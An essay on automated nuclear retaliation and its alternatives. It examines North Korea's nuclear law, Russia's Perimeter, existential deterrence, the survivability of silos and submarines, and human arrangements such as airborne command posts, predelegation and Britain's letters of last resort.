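North Korea has publicly promised automatic nuclear retaliation but kept quiet about how it would work. In September 2022 its parliament replaced a 2013 law on nuclear forces with a new one, according to *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. Under the new law, Kim Jong Un keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an enemy attack endangers his command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

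North Korea's law is fairly clearly aimed at South Korea, which has openly described plans to strike the North's missile launchers and leadership. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), North Korea may have concluded that an enemy could prevent a nuclear launch with a single strike on Kim. North Korea uses the law to warn such an enemy that killing Kim would not save it from retaliation.

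The meaning of "automatically" is much less clear. It could mean that a computer launches the weapons or that officers follow standing orders. Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's forces, thought a computerized system was unlikely, according to *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters report reprinted by Lincoln Daily News.

The arrangements that analysts have considered most closely rely on people, and each carries risks for Kim. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes two. In one, authority passes to a successor. But naming an heir could create a rival while Kim is alive, and after his death the heir might, in order to survive, decide not to retaliate. In the other, Kim makes the decision himself and gives military commanders some discretion in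 carrying it out, which means trusting them with the weapons. A machine would avoid both problems, but it could launch by mistake while Kim was alive and well.

The version of North Korea's constitution that South Korea made public in May 2026 suggests that retaliation would be left to people rather than a machine. In the Institute for the Study of War's translation, Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate" authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation and doubts whether Kim would do it. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), however, judges that North Korea has probably had such plans for years and that Article 89 advertises them to audiences at home and abroad.

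Reports can overstate such a claim. Fox News reported in May 2026 that North Korea had updated its policy to order an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangered its command system. But the words it quoted closely match the 2022 law, and Article 89 only permits Kim to delegate.

North Korea's threat to retaliate if Kim is killed could deter South Korea and the United States even if they don't believe a computer would carry it out. An officer who has orders to fire and might obey them already makes killing Kim riskier, and with Seoul at stake, even a small risk could be enough to deter an attack. Both governments responded publicly to the 2022 law by repeating that they wanted North Korea to give up its weapons, but those statements don't show whether or how they changed their war plans.

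The vagueness also has a drawback. The law would apply when an attack puts the command system "in danger", which could happen long before Kim was dead. In a conventional war, South Korea might bomb a communications centre without knowing whether North Korea would count that as an attack on nuclear command. If South Korean commanders took the law literally, they would have a reason to leave such targets alone. They might also conclude that if they attacked any of them, they should try to destroy every launcher at the same time.

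### Medvedev's reminder

In late July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, was trading insults online with President Trump, who had shortened his deadline for Russia to make peace in Ukraine. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev wrote that Trump should remember how dangerous the "fabled" Dead Hand could be. The next day, 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to be in "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that American submarines were always on duty and that everyone should be careful about nuclear rhetoric.

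Medvedev's remark was a poor test of whether automation makes threats more credible. He did not claim that Russia had switched Perimeter on or say what would set it off, and he had no authority to switch it on himself. If it would respond only to a nuclear attack, Trump could keep his deadline and impose any sanctions he liked without triggering it. To put pressure on him over Ukraine, Medvedev would have needed to claim that the machine would respond to something Trump was planning to do.

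Trump answered with a military signal of his own, but he might have answered any nuclear threat from a senior Russian in the same way, so his response does not show whether he believed in the Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz asked people whether NATO should cross Putin's line, and asked the public about military spending, but their published results do not cover whether Britain should move its own nuclear forces in reply.

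## Whether uncertain retaliation already deters

Lowther and McGiffin thought that deterrence required an adversary to see American retaliation as guaranteed. In their 2019 article, they wrote that the psychology of deterrence had not changed, but that shrinking decision time was altering how adversaries weighed risk against reward. Many strategists would answer that any sane government would be deterred without a guarantee. If a modest chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to prevent an attack, a machine that makes retaliation nearly certain adds danger but very little deterrence.

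### Existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, named this view "existential deterrence" in "The Bishops and the Bomb" (The New York Review of Books, June 1983). He was reviewing a letter on nuclear war by the American Catholic bishops and a presidential commission's report on strategic forces. He argued that anyone who starts a nuclear war faces terrible uncertainties, and that these uncertainties deter regardless of what governments have declared or planned.

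Bundy also thought that very little destruction would be enough to deter. In 1978, he said that losing even one city would be unthinkably horrifying and called it "inhuman" for analysts to set acceptable levels of death, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*. The Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reports his later judgement that the danger of nuclear war had always been a powerful deterrent, even when one side seemed to have a first-strike capability.

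Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, a shortened version of his paper "Finite Counterforce", explained how a doubtful threat can still deter. He imagined a burglar outside the house of a man who keeps a tiger. A fairly sensible burglar would stay away rather than try to predict what the tiger would do and plan around it. He would stay away even if he was carrying something that a salesman swore would stop a tiger. A cautious government would treat an enemy's arsenal the same way. Even if someone proved to it that a ruined country would have no reason to retaliate, it would distrust the proof, exaggerate the chance that the proof was wrong, and then give that chance more weight than it deserved. Lewis concluded that the credibility problem "more or less solves itself".

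The political scientist Robert Jervis put more stress on physical vulnerability in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once each superpower could destroy the other no matter who struck first, extra weapons and cleverer war plans brought little political advantage, because neither side could protect its own cities.

The claim that some chance of retaliation is enough to prevent a deliberate attack in peacetime is easily confused with a much bolder one, that plans and postures hardly matter, so almost any arsenal will deter in almost any situation. Lewis thought that some arsenals were dangerous, although he can sound as if he held the bolder view because he wrote that military capacities matter and that intentions, incentives and declarations do not. A force able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons works best if it fires first, and it gives the enemy a reason to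 use those weapons before losing them. He therefore wanted forces too small to tempt either side into a first strike, and he thought that command systems able to function after an attack would be extremely valuable.

Kilgour and Zagare object that Bundy and others who believe in existential deterrence simply assume that conflicts escalate, as if by a half-automatic process. Existential deterrence depends heavily on that assumption. If any nuclear attack would very probably grow into a general war, there is no need to build a machine to make sure of it. But if leaders could stop after a limited exchange, an enemy might hope to get away with a small attack, and the mere existence of an arsenal would deter less.

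### What more certainty is worth

The condition for deterrence derived at the beginning, p > G/(G + L), shows why the modest version is so plausible. If an attacker would gain 5 from an unanswered strike and lose 100 from retaliation, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5 percent. A 70 percent chance of retaliation would already deter this attacker, so raising it to 99 percent adds nothing. If the cautious enemy that Lewis described treated every chance of retaliation as three times its true size, a true chance of 1.6 percent would deter it.

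A government can't be sure what sort of attacker it will face, or in what circumstances, so the value of raising the chance of retaliation from 70 to 99 percent is the chance that a future attacker's threshold will lie between those two figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 970 of every 1,000 crises the rival's threshold is below 5 percent, in 20 it is between 5 and 70 percent, in 6 it is between 70 and 99 percent, and in 4 the rival would attack even if retaliation were certain. The machine would then prevent an attack in 6 of every 1,000 crises. By the rule given earlier for leaving the machine on, it is worth having only if the chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis is below 0.6 percent.

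Much of the argument over deterrence is about how many crises belong in those last two groups. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, divides experts into optimists and pessimists. Optimists think a small probability of terrible retaliation will stop most rational attackers. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work against the most aggressive enemies and in the worst moments of a war, when a government may be enraged or desperate. They also disagree about how much damage the defender must threaten, with optimists thinking that threatening to destroy a couple of cities is plenty.

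Press points out that nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists about their own weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union always aimed at assured destruction, and most other nuclear states seem to have wanted something similar. China was the exception for decades, keeping a small, vulnerable arsenal and saying it did not need assured retaliation, but it has since begun to build a much more secure force.

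This is fair evidence that governments do not believe the bolder claim, but it is weaker evidence on whether the modest claim is true. Governments buy weapons for prestige and domestic politics as well as safety, and nobody attacked China while its arsenal was vulnerable, though perhaps nobody wanted to. The pessimists in government mostly bought forces that could survive an attack, which raises s, the chance that enough weapons survive and get through, and very few tried to remove the human decision.

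### When waiting looks worse than attacking

The case for automation is stronger in a crisis. The reasoning so far applies to an attacker who loses nothing by holding back, but Wohlstetter insisted that "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks". He listed situations in which Soviet leaders might have thought it safer to strike than to wait: disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading from the satellite states into Russia, or fear of an American attack.

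If waiting has an expected loss of W, as in the earlier calculation, the probability of retaliation must exceed (G + W)/(G + L) to deter an attack. The table keeps G at 5 and L at 100, and compares the earlier example's 36 percent chance of retaliation by a state with vulnerable command with the 90 percent chance when that state has a flawless machine.

| Expected loss from waiting (W) | Retaliation must be likelier than | Does 36 percent deter? | Does 90 percent deter? |
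|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 33% | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 60 | 62% | No | Yes |
| 80 | 81% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 100% | No | No |

In the third and fourth rows, the machine prevents a nuclear war. A defender of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal should rely on cases like these. Their 2024 design fits such cases fairly well, because the president would switch the system to automatic only in a nuclear crisis.

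Such cases are probably rare. If the rival would lose 100 by being hit first and had nothing else to fear, a W of 60 would mean that it put the chance of being hit first at 60 percent. It would then think that it was probably already at war. The benefit also depends on the defender's command being weak to begin with. A state whose retaliation is already 70 percent likely needs the machine only when W rises above about 68.

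There are also crises in which automated retaliation cannot deter an attack. A first strike may destroy many of the weapons that would have retaliated, so the attacker loses less by striking first than by being struck. If the rival would now lose 60 from retaliation but still lose 100 from waiting to be hit, a W of 60 is enough to make it attack even if retaliation is certain. Wohlstetter compared an extreme version of this to a gun duel in a Western, where each side's only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. He proposed protecting the retaliatory force, which gives both sides less reason to strike first.

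The machine may also raise W, because a rival that thinks the machine might launch by mistake has one more reason to fear waiting. In the second row of the table, W is 30 and a 36 percent chance of retaliation is just enough to deter. The defender in this example then announces that its system is in automatic mode. The rival thinks the machine has a 20 percent chance of working through a well-planned first strike, so its estimate of the chance of retaliation rises to about 47 percent. But the rival also thinks the machine adds 15 percentage points to its own chance of being hit if it waits, which raises W to 45 and the threshold to almost 48 percent. Its estimate is now just below the threshold, so the rival is no longer deterred.

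A 15-point fear of a mistaken launch is large, and the result depends on the rival's doubts about whether the machine would survive. If the rival were sure that the machine would survive and launch, it would put the chance of retaliation at 90 percent, and striking first would look better only if it thought a mistaken launch was about 60 percent likely. The danger therefore comes from a machine that looks both prone to error and easy to disable. A rival, especially one with good hackers, could well see a new and secret computer system that way.

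Existential deterrence makes the problem worse. It relies on governments exaggerating small chances of catastrophe, and if they do, they will also exaggerate the chance of a false launch.

A system that reassures its owner's leaders, as Yarynich said Perimeter did, also gives a rival that knows about it less reason to fear an early launch. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a system that waits for nuclear explosions. But Press notes that a varied and survivable arsenal also lets its owners avoid assuming the worst about every ambiguous warning, and that benefit does not require automation.

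### The case that retaliation is fragile

These arguments all assume that the probability of retaliation is well above zero. Wohlstetter thought that people who relied on the balance of terror had never checked this assumption. He wrote that deterrence "is not automatic" and that a sensible enemy would design its attack to exploit whatever weakness it found in the defender's forces.

Wohlstetter made two points that bear on existential deterrence, more than twenty years before Bundy named it. One was a warning against taking comfort from uncertainties that the other side does not share. A defender may not know how many missiles the attacker has or how accurate they are, but the attacker knows much more and can choose when to attack. He recalled that the commander of British forces in the Far East had found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan" on 3 December 1941, less than a week before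 Japan attacked.

His other point was that L might be lower than people assumed. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its planners expected a clumsy retaliation by a few surviving bombers against cities with shelters, they might expect fewer deaths than that. He estimated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if the city had no shelters, but about 60 if it had good ones.

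These arguments were much stronger in 1959 than they are now, though Wohlstetter's warning about uncertainty has weakened less. Most American weapons were then on bombers at a limited number of airfields, and submarines carrying long-range missiles had not yet gone on patrol. Also, probably no present-day government would be as calm about losing several cities as his imaginary planners were.

In "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981), John Steinbruner argued that American planners had paid too much attention to protecting missiles and too little to the people who command them. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* similarly argues that technological change over recent decades has made arsenals, and especially command systems, less survivable.

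This is the version of the fragility argument that supports automation, because automation is meant to raise c, the chance that an order gets through. But the effect in peacetime is small. Suppose an attacker thought decapitation would succeed nine times out of ten, and the other figures stayed at 0.9 for surviving weapons and 0.8 for willingness. The chance of retaliation would still be about 7 percent, above the 5 percent that deters an attacker with G at 5 and L at 100. The remaining weakness would matter only to an attacker who was already desperate.

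### Accuracy and the survival of silos

In an influential 2017 paper, *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear weapons are becoming vulnerable again, and conclude that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". States have protected their weapons mainly by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press think better accuracy is defeating the first method and better sensors are eroding the second.

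According to the International Security brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent today. Attackers can also aim more warheads at each silo. Press explains that they used to be limited to two, because the explosion of one warhead could destroy the next to arrive, but that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit.

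The table shows what this would mean for an attack on 200 silos if each warhead has a 90 percent chance of success and the failures are independent.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Average number of silos left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from two warheads to three turns an attack that would probably fail into one that would probably work. A real attack would go less smoothly because some missiles would fail on the way, one design fault could affect many of them at once, and the defender might launch before the warheads arrived. The table also leaves out all weapons outside silos.

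Even in the last row, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survives. Bundy would have thought that enough to deter an attack, and the calculation supports his view if one surviving missile could inflict a loss of 100. But one missile would do far less damage than a whole arsenal. If the attacker expected to lose only 20 from it, the threshold would rise to 20 percent, and an 18 percent chance would be too low to deter. A perfectly reliable automated system would not change this, because the 18 percent already assumes that any surviving missile is certain to be launched.

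Improved accuracy therefore supports automated retaliation much less than it first appears to. Accuracy reduces s, but a machine that waits for the attack to land raises only c and w. A machine that launches the missiles on warning, before the warheads reach them, would also save weapons that the attack would otherwise have destroyed, but it would be acting on sensor readings alone. Press, who takes the threat to silos very seriously, says that a state can still build a robust deterrent without launching on warning. He recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile weapons on several kinds of launcher, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once.

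### Submarines and mobile missiles

Whether the United States' weapons would survive depends largely on its submarines. Press warns against trusting them too much. During parts of the Cold War, the American navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and Soviet leaders often did not know how bad their position was. A submarine force can go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most exposed without its owner noticing.

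Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more optimistic. They discussed how artificial intelligence affects second-strike forces in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which followed their essay on the subject in Foreign Affairs. Lalwani said that one way to undermine a rival's deterrent would be to destroy its whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", which would mean locating every weapon, including the submarines and mobile launchers. According to the published summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, artificial intelligence could help by combining data from many sensors or recognising the movements of mobile missiles in satellite images. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and the attacker would have to find all the submarines at the same time. On land, the defender can use decoys,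 camouflage and tunnels, move its launchers at night, or attack the satellites.

Finding everything at once is very hard. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. But Press's history suggests that the chances may not be independent. A new way of detecting submarines might expose the whole fleet together, and having ten would then be little safer than having one.

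Other recent writers are more worried, though mostly about the future. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, suggests that widespread sensors, artificial intelligence and precise conventional weapons may together threaten mobile nuclear forces. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, argues that non-nuclear weapons are already reducing confidence that second-strike forces would survive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but expects that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Missile defence adds to the concern because it might intercept the few missiles that survived an attack. *WMD* (2025), a chapter from the US National Defense University's press, says that pursuing Golden Dome, the planned American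 missile shield, could temporarily threaten Russia's and China's hopes of a secure second strike.

Nobody outside a few governments can settle this, and even they may be wrong about their own submarines. The public evidence indicates that the strongest states' nuclear forces would very probably survive a first strike today, but that this could change within the working life of the submarines now being built. A paper in International Security predicts that, as the trend continues, the most powerful states will still be able to keep their weapons safe, while those with smaller arsenals will increasingly struggle to do so.

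If so, the United States, for which Lowther and McGiffin proposed their automated system, is among the states that need one least. Leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang would feel more pressure to automate because they have more reason to fear a first strike on their weapons and command. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to carry out such strikes, which would increase that fear. In a crisis, American leaders might then have to worry that another state's automated system was about to launch by mistake.

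## Ways to assure retaliation without automating the decision

Governments have several ways to make retaliation more certain while leaving the decision to people. An attack can prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons, killing the leader or breaking the link between them, and each safeguard protects against only one or two of these failures. O'Brien thought such safeguards, which he called affordable and well understood, made an American dead hand unnecessary. His suggestions included mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, and British-style sealed orders for submarine captains.

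### Missile submarines at sea

A nuclear-powered submarine can stay hidden underwater for months. An enemy cannot destroy its missiles without finding it, so the crew can wait until long after an attack to launch them. In the formula p = s × c × w, submarines raise s, the chance that enough weapons survive and get through.

Britain now relies on submarines alone and has kept at least one on patrol since 1969. Gower (2019), who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence as a rear admiral, writes in *United Kingdom* that the missiles have had no assigned targets since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. In a crisis the prime minister can secretly shorten that notice. An enemy might be alarmed to see bombers dispersing to other airfields, but a submarine already at sea gives no such sign. When a launch order arrives, two officers other than the captain check that it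 is authentic.

Submarines do not solve the problem of a dead leader or a broken communications link. They also mostly receive messages without replying, because transmitting may reveal their position. Gower says Britain could not tolerate a command system that required the submarine to reply. A government that sent an order might therefore never know whether it had arrived.

A small fleet has its own risks. Food is the only supply that limits how long a British missile submarine can stay out, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Deploys Three Royal Navy Vanguard-Class Submarines* (2026), and HMS Vanguard spent more than 200 days at sea in 2025. HMS Vengeance returned in November 2026 after a record seven months. *Rezerviștii britanici au primit o scrisoare de la Ministerul Apărării*, a Romanian news report from Antena 3, attributes such long patrols to overdue refits of the other submarines. When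 only one submarine is on patrol, a single collision or successful enemy search could leave Britain unable to retaliate.

### Command posts and relays in the air

An enemy knows where most command posts on the ground are, so the United States also puts some in aircraft. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command flew one called Looking Glass, whose crew could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. As The War Zone's *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite* explains, the crew could send orders to the missile launch centres or, in certain circumstances, launch the missiles from their silos by remote control.

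Other aircraft relayed orders to submarines, a mission that the US Navy calls TACAMO, short for Take Charge and Move Out. They used very low frequency radio because seawater absorbs higher frequencies almost at once. A radio signal loses nearly two thirds of its strength over a depth of about

δ = 1/√(πfμσ),

where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of the water and σ its conductivity. In seawater this is about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz but less than 2 centimetres at 300 megahertz. A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, so the aircraft has to trail a very long wire as an antenna. According to OKDiario's *El Hércules cumplió esta misión nuclear de 1963 a 1993* (2026), the navy wants leaders to be able to cancel strikes over this link as well as order them.

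The navy's 16 E-6B aircraft now perform both missions, with crews in the air around the clock. The US Air Force has four larger E-4Bs, from which the president or defence secretary could run a war. An E-4B can carry up to 111 people and fly for 12 hours without refuelling, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Avionul Apocalipsei” este din nou în mișcare*, and is shielded against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

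These aircraft mainly guard against a broken communications link and the loss of headquarters on the ground. They also help if the leader is killed, provided someone entitled to take over is on board. But an aircraft parked on a runway is an easy target, and one in flight eventually needs fuel and somewhere to land. The E-4Bs are also more than 51 years old on average, according to FlightGlobal's *Sierra Nevada begins flight testing E-4C ‘Doomsday’ aircraft*.

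Replacements are coming, but slowly. The first E-4C flew in August 2025, and Military Times' *Flight tests begin on US Air Force’s new ‘doomsday plane’* (2025) reports that the $13 billion contract for five of them runs until July 2036. The navy has chosen the E-130J, a version of the Hercules transport, for TACAMO. It accepted the first airframe on 15 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for the E-130J TACAMO aircraft*, but contractors have yet to install the mission equipment, which is heavy for an aircraft of this size. UA.News' *US Navy allocates $1.13bn for three E-130J aircraft* (2026) cites a July report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that the decision to start production had been delayed by about a year.

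The E-130J will fly lower and slower than the E-6B, but it can use smaller airfields, which would help if an attack destroyed the main bases. It will not take over the Looking Glass mission. *Hải quân Mỹ tiếp nhận máy bay C-130J đầu tiên* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says the air force has a separate programme for that.

### The Emergency Rocket Communications System

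In 1961 Strategic Air Command began work on a way to send orders even if an attack had destroyed its command posts on the ground and in the air. The resulting Emergency Rocket Communications System replaced the warhead on a Minuteman missile with two radio transmitters. After launch, the transmitters would broadcast a recorded attack order to every bomber and ground-based nuclear unit within line of sight.

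People decided what the order said, and only its broadcast was automatic. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) describes how a launch officer recorded the coded message by reading it aloud, letter by letter, while a deputy checked it. If the officer made a mistake, they recorded the message again. The transmitter came on about half a minute after the rocket's last stage stopped firing.

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* says the system could broadcast for up to 30 minutes. In test flights over the Pacific, receivers could read the message for 14 to 22 minutes, long enough for the payload to repeat it several times. A payload that coasts for 30 minutes climbs to roughly 2,300 kilometres, where it has a line of sight to receivers about 4,700 kilometres away. But the transmitters used ultra-high frequencies, so they could not have reached a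 submarine deep underwater.

The air force set up a temporary version at three sites in Nebraska in 1963 and put the system on Minuteman missiles in Missouri in 1967. The museum says there were six of these missiles at first, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* says ten. The rockets could replace a broken communications link, but they were no help if nobody was left to issue an order. They also had to leave their silos before enemy warheads destroyed them. An airborne Looking Glass crew could launch them remotely if the usual communications failed.

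The air force retired the system in 1991 because it had secure communications satellites. That was reasonable as long as the satellites would survive. If planners now doubt that the satellites would survive, they could bring back the rockets without automating any part of the decision to retaliate.

### Successors and dispersal

If the US president dies, the vice president takes over, followed by the Speaker of the House and others in an order set by law. This works only if a successor survives and can communicate with the nuclear forces. Spreading leaders among several sites, as the United States did in the Cold War, makes it harder for an enemy to kill them all.

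In a crisis, a British prime minister can name nuclear deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. Gower says this is meant to prevent an assassination or a decapitation strike from paralysing the government. The deputies need not follow the normal order of political succession, so the prime minister can choose people who understand the job and keep them apart.

The main danger is confusion about who is in charge. Officials have to confirm that the president is dead and find the most senior survivor, and the forces have to recognise that person's orders as genuine. In a badly damaged country, two people might each believe they were president. A successor may also know little about the war plans. These problems would take time to sort out, but submarines at sea would allow for that because they could still retaliate later.

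### American predelegation

Predelegation covers both the leader's death and a loss of communications, because a surviving commander already has the authority to act. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*, reproduces a policy statement from President Eisenhower's first term that left the president to decide on any such authority. Eisenhower first granted it for weapons that defended American airspace. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, required commanders to use only as many weapons as they needed and to report to the president immediately afterwards.

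Eisenhower signed a general authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published the first documentary proof of predelegation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions themselves, with some passages still secret.

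The advance instructions to commanders covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired at it by a submarine, and major attacks on American forces abroad. Commanders could act only until they could reach the president or a successor. The version for Strategic Air Command, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied if a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred" and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander had to confirm the attack by a procedure the president had approved.

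The response depended on what the enemy had attacked. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory. If the enemy had attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not automatically against the Soviet Union. In both cases, commanders first had to "make every effort" to consult the president if they could do so without losing their command. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents wanted to stop a battle in Europe from turning into a general nuclear war.

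Commanders had more freedom over the high seas and in the upper atmosphere, where they could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire, without consulting anyone. Eisenhower considered this much less serious because the explosions would be far from cities.

Eisenhower worried about misuse and was closely involved in drafting the instructions. He wanted to prevent commanders from assuming the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958, he said that giving this authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he insisted that only six or seven senior commanders read the instructions. If each person with the authority had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the yearly risk of misuse would be about 0.7 percent with seven such people and nearly 5 percent with fifty.

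Burr points out that the instructions still did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If a conventional attack had overrun those forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

Kennedy tacitly kept the arrangements, and Johnson approved nearly identical instructions in March 1964. Later that year Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any existed. McGeorge Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

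Scholars first wrote openly about the instructions in the early 1980s. Until then, the instructions could have deterred Soviet leaders only if spies had found out about them or Moscow had assumed that something like them existed. Less is public about later presidents. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that some elements of predelegation were still in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

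### The British letters of last resort

Every new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each missile submarine. They contain orders for use if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in their place. Andy Burnham faced this task in July 2026. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes the procedure. The head of the armed forces and other officers bring several drafts, which the prime minister can use or ignore, and a shredder for the unused drafts and notes. Each letter then goes into a safe inside another safe on a submarine, and the previous prime minister's letter is destroyed unread.

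No government has published a letter, but most accounts give the same four options:

- retaliate;
- do not retaliate;
- place the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia;
- leave the decision to the captain.

The captain must first establish that the British state no longer exists, without being able to radio home to ask. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is to listen over several days for *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme. A silent radio could also mean a broken transmitter, so the captain needs other evidence. Gower writes only that the process is exhaustive, has many steps and takes a considerable time. The process apparently started sooner on Britain's earlier Polaris submarines. In 1983 a captain could open a letter from the head of the fleet if there had evidently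 been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if four hours had passed without any British naval transmissions. That letter set out when to open the prime minister's letter.

A captain whose orders are to retaliate would also need to know who had attacked. This might be hard to work out from the middle of an ocean, especially if the missiles had come from another submarine. According to Gower, British submarines carry the information they need to strike a wide range of possible adversaries, but the captain could not use it to identify the attacker.

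The letters can also be out of date. Naval Gazing (2026) recounts Tony Blair's irritation that a submarine which sailed shortly before he took office in 1997 carried John Major's letter. Long patrols make this more common. If HMS Vengeance was away for the seven months before November 2026, it carried the orders of Burnham's predecessor for more than three months after Burnham became prime minister.

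Prime ministers who order retaliation in their letters make that decision in peacetime, much as the president would under Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 proposal. But someone still assesses the actual attack before any missile is launched, and the crew still has to carry out the order.

A letter would not necessarily order retaliation. According to the Prindle Institute, James Callaghan is the only former prime minister to have indicated that he would have retaliated, and he said he would have regretted it for the rest of his life. Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have decided against retaliating. Gower answers that an enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate, whatever the prime minister has written.

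### Whether these methods are enough

One argument for relying on these methods is that a decapitation attack would have to defeat all of them at once. Suppose a president and any successors have four separate ways to send an order, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent.

The four routes may not be independent. A cyberattack on shared codes, for example, could disable them all at once. If the chance of such a common failure is 10 percent, the chance of losing every route rises to about 10.7 percent. A fifth route with the same weakness would reduce it only to 10.2 percent. Making the routes different from one another is therefore more useful than adding more. An automated system that relied on the same codes or links would be vulnerable to the same failure.

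Another argument is that speed matters mainly for missiles in silos and bombers on the ground, because a submarine can wait for days. Britain's nuclear force has neither, so a captain can spend days checking whether the country has been destroyed. The United States would lose many weapons if it waited, but if its submarines survived, it could still retaliate once a successor took charge and restored contact.

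A supporter of automation can reply that all of these routes still need a valid order and a person willing to carry it out. None guarantees that willingness, and Healey's answer shows why an attacker might gamble on a refusal. This is a fair reply, but it matters only if a substantial chance of retaliation would not deter the attacker.

A stronger objection is that methods that work without a living leader loosen control over the weapons. An officer with predelegated authority might misread a loss of contact or exceed the instructions. O'Brien's suggestion of letters for American submarines would also loosen control, because the crews would have to be able to launch without any message from outside. Britain accepts this on its own submarines, which have no permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation.

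An attack might still leave the United States with submarines at sea but nobody to command them. A machine could then give the order to retaliate, but leaders could instead leave orders in a letter or delegate launch authority in advance. A submarine captain would have days to discover that the country had not been attacked after all, far longer than a machine designed to launch within minutes.

| Method | Failure covered | Who decides | Main risk |
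|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines at sea | Destroyed weapons | The national leader or a successor | An enemy finds them, or no order reaches them |
| Airborne command posts | Destroyed headquarters and broken links; a dead leader if a successor is aboard | The national leader or a successor | Destruction on the ground; limited time in the air |
| Relay aircraft | Broken link to submarines | The person who issued the order | Too few aircraft survive or stay in the air |
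| Emergency Rocket Communications System (retired) | Broken link to bombers and ground-based forces | The person who issued the order | Destruction before launch; a short broadcast |
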